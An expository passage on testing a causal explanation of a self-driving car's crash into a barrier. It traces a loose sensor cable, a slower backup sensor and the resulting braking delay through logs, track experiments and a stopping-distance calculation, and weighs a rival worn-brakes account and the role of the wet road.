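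She starts with one of Farrell's three standards, the evidence that each event occurred. A mechanic finds the cable loose, but the crash could have loosened it. The car's log shows that the cable was loose before the crash, because it records an error from the main sensor and a switch to the backup two seconds before the barrier came into view. A separate recorder shows that the brakes came on 0.3 seconds after the barrier appeared.

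Next she intervenes on each link. On a wet test track with a foam barrier, she unplugs the cable, and the software switches to the backup in all 20 runs. The brakes come on after 0.3 seconds each time, and the car hits the foam. She then leaves the backup in charge but triggers the brakes herself after 0.1 seconds, the main sensor's usual delay, and the car stops in time. So the delay made the difference between stopping and hitting the barrier. This agrees with a simple calculation:

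stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

| Case | Delay | Deceleration | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, wet road | 0.3 s | 5 m/s² | 13 m | Hits the barrier |
| Main sensor, wet road | 0.1 s | 5 m/s² | 11 m | Stops 1 m short |
| Backup, dry road | 0.3 s | 8 m/s² | 9.25 m | Stops 2.75 m short |

She still has to test whether the first event caused the last. The main sensor might take longer than usual to recognise this kind of barrier. If it needed 0.3 seconds, the car would have hit the barrier even with the cable plugged in, and the loose cable would not explain the crash, although every link had passed its test. So she plugs the cable back in, changes nothing else and lets the car drive itself. It stops short of the foam in 19 of 20 runs.

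Finally, she tests a rival account. A newspaper reported that a passenger complained about the car's brakes a week before the crash and that the company never replied. The complaint is real, and an ignored warning followed by a disaster makes a satisfying story, like that of the statue of Mitys. But if worn brakes had caused the collision, the car would have slowed less sharply than others do on that road in the rain. The recorder shows a deceleration of 5 m/s², which is normal for those conditions. New brakes would not have prevented the crash, so she rejects this account.

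The wet road and the loose cable can both have mattered, so the wet road is not a rival in the same sense. On a dry road, even the slower backup would have stopped the car in time. The manufacturer's account is true, but it should mention the rain, or readers will conclude that the backup is too slow in any weather.
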